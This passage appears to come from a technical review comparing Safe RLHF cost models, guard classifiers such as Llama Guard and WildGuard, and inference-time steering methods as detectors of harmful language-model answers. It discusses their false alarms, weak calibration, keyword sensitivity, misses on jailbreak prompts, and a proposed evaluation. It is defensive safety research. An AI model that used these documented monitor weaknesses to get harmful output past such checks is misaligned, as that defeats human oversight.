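The cost model flagged every unsafe answer, but it also flagged 91% of the safe ones. Its accuracy was only slightly higher than the 53.4% that flagging every answer would have given. Dai and colleagues reported 85.83%, and the reason for the difference is unclear without rerunning both tests. They may have used different versions of the cost model or different samples, or one of them may contain a mistake.

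### New kinds of request

Raising the threshold above zero would fix the false alarms if the cost model still ranked harmful answers above safe ones. Pandit and colleagues don't report an AUC, but another of their experiments suggests that the ranking is weak on unfamiliar prompts.

The researchers drew 1,000 prompts from their own collection, which includes jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play). A model trained with Safe RLHF answered them, and human experts judged the answers. The cost model passed only 94 answers, of which 8 (8.5%) were harmful. The plain classifier passed 786, of which 72 (9.2%) were harmful.

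The cost model rejected at least 628 safe answers, yet the few it passed were hardly safer than those the classifier passed. If the cost model had ranked the answers well, the 94 with the lowest scores should have been almost all safe. This version of the classifier had the advantage of training on other examples from the same collection, but that doesn't explain why the cost model passed unsafe answers.

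Pandit and colleagues also used XSTest, a benchmark of 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that contain alarming words. Human reviewers judged that the Safe RLHF model had responded properly to 179 of the harmful prompts and 221 of the harmless ones. The cost model's ratings put those numbers at 14 and 18. It rated one reply as unsafe although the reply refused to help with social engineering and called it dangerous and unethical. Pandit and colleagues conclude that the cost model reacts to keywords more than to meaning.

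### Does ranking cause the false alarms?

They also blame the ranking term in the loss. When two answers are both safe but one is slightly worse, this term raises the worse one's score, perhaps above zero, the threshold for harmful answers. In their example, five answers produce ten comparisons but only five labels. If the safer answer scores −0.9, the loss is then lowest when the other scores about 0.1.

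This example doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which counts both labels again in every comparison. With equal numbers of comparisons and labels for the slightly worse answer, its best score $C$ satisfies

$$\sigma(C)=\sigma(-0.9-C),$$

which gives $C=-0.45$. The answer stays on the safe side, so the ranking term alone shouldn't cause false alarms if the network can set each score freely.

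The ranking term distorts calibration. An engineer who reads $\sigma(C)$ as the probability of harm would take a score of −0.45 to mean a 39% chance of harm, even though every label for that answer was "safe". Neither Dai and colleagues nor Pandit and colleagues report a calibration error for the cost model.

Temperature scaling, a common fix for poor calibration, divides every score by the same constant. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as content moderators, found that it reduced calibration error for every model without changing any of their safe or harmful labels. Temperature scaling wouldn't remove any of the cost model's 422 false alarms either, because a positive score divided by a positive constant is still positive. To remove any of them, the engineer would also have to move the threshold.

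### Purpose-built safety classifiers

Developers also train language models specifically to detect harmful text. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested several on answers from the Safe RLHF data. Llama Guard 3 flagged 17.7% of safe answers and missed 35.8% of harmful ones. Its predecessor, Llama Guard 2, flagged 21.3% and missed 28.3%.

These classifiers missed far more harmful answers than the cost model did in Pandit and colleagues' test, but raised far fewer false alarms. The figures don't show which signal is better, because the thresholds differ and the test samples may too. The classifiers' definition of harm may also differ from that of the crowdworkers who labelled the data.

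F1 scores can be especially misleading here. *RealGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores on Safe RLHF answers of 0.64 for the classifier WildGuard and 0.70 for Roblox Guard. Pandit and colleagues' counts imply a higher F1 of 0.72 for the cost model, but flagging every answer in their test would score 0.70.

*Iris Content Guard* (2026) compared a new classifier with other models more fairly by setting each model's threshold to flag at most 5% of safe answers. The new classifier caught 93.2% of harmful answers, and the next best model caught 65.7%. Another model had the second-highest F1 in the test, 81.3%, but caught only 48.3% of harmful answers at this limit.

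The choice of safe examples can also affect the measured detection rate. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), the classifier ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate when the harmless requests were ordinary instructions. It caught 15% to 31% when they were alarming-sounding but harmless requests from XSTest. WildGuard caught at least 97.5% in every combination.

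No published study appears to compare a Safe RLHF cost model with these classifiers at equal false-alarm rates. *SEDATE* (2026) comes close. It tests a way of making answers less aggressive and scores the answers with both the Safe RLHF cost model and Llama Guard 3, but uses them as independent judges of that method. With human labels for the same answers, researchers could work out which judge was more accurate.

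### Steering an answer as it is written

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, use a cost model and a critic while a language model is writing. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives each answer a safety budget of 10 and updates what remains by

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma},\qquad z_0=10,\quad\gamma=0.999,$$

where $c_t$ is the cost model's score for the text so far.

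The critic takes the language model's internal activity and the remaining budget as input. It predicts whether any budget will be left at the end and how helpful the answer will be. Ji and colleagues trained it afterwards on sampled answers that the cost model had scored, so it isn't a by-product of constrained training.

The program generates 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, penalises those it predicts will exceed the budget, and keeps the best quarter. If none is acceptable, it tries again and avoids the tokens that failed. Ji and colleagues tested this on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety-related prompts with 3,400 test examples. The table shows the share of answers that stayed within budget and the average time per answer.

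| Method | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-7B-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 29.5%, 1.1 s | 75.9%, 1.2 s |
| InferenceGuard without the critic | 88.1%, 65 s | 99.7%, 39 s |
| InferenceGuard with the critic | 91.0%, 71 s | 100%, 39 s |

Most of the improvement came from searching with the cost model's scores, and the critic added at most three percentage points. "Safe" here means within budget according to the same cost model that steered the search. If that model assigns a low cost to a harmful answer, the search accepts the answer and the evaluation counts it as safe. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

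The paper proves that an optimal policy would stay within budget with probability one, if such a policy exists. A finite search with a learned critic doesn't have this guarantee, and 9% of Alpaca's answers still exceeded the budget. The proof also assumes that costs are never negative, but this kind of cost model gives safe answers negative scores.

The experiment also illustrates why a fixed multiplier limits the cost of individual answers poorly. Choosing the best of 500 Alpaca answers with λ = 5 gave an average cost of −1.27, but only 52.2% of the chosen answers stayed within budget. Choosing by the remaining budget instead raised the average cost to 0.42 but kept 65.7% of the chosen answers within budget.

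### From steering to an alarm

InferenceGuard changes the answer without alerting anyone, so its results provide little evidence of how well it would work as a monitor. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also steers a frozen model's output, by trading off reward against cost.

An engineer could use InferenceGuard's critic as a monitor by recording its predicted chance of staying within budget during ordinary generation and raising an alarm when that chance is too low. The critic suits this use because Ji and colleagues trained it on answers that the language model wrote without steering. They don't report how often its predictions were right, how many false alarms it would cause, or how early in an answer it could detect harm.

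Other methods train a runtime monitor from the start. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) checks a safety value function at every token and can stop the answer when the function indicates that harm is inevitable. *PGuard* (2026) gives each token a risk score and lets the operator decide whether to report, interrupt or steer.

Early warning matters even more when a language model acts as an agent, because by the time harm is obvious there may be no safe action left. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) trains a monitor together with a fallback policy, so that alarms come while the fallback can still help. In its experiments, Llama Guard could not reliably detect critical states early enough for recovery.

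### The missing experiment

A direct test would compare the cost model and cost critic from one Safe RLHF run with WildGuard, with a streaming detector such as PGuard, and with a plain classifier trained on the same labels. The comparison with the plain classifier would show whether constrained training helps detection.

The prompts should include familiar harmful requests, jailbreaks, and harmless requests with alarming words. Testers should leave one of the 14 harm categories out of all the training data they control, then test on that category. The language model should finish every answer, even after an alarm, so people who can't see the scores can judge whether the answer was harmful.

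Testers would set each detector's threshold to flag at most 1% or 5% of a separate set of safe answers. For the critic and the streaming detector, this limit should apply to the highest score in each answer. Testers would then report the share of harmful answers caught, how much of each answer the model had written when the detector flagged it, and how well the predicted probabilities matched the outcomes.

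At Beaver-v3's rate of 2.45%, testers would need about 8,200 answers to get 200 harmful ones. Alpaca-7B produces harmful answers much more often, but its answers would be suitable only for testing the cost model and the classifiers, because the critic's forecasts are based on the fine-tuned model writing the rest of the answer.
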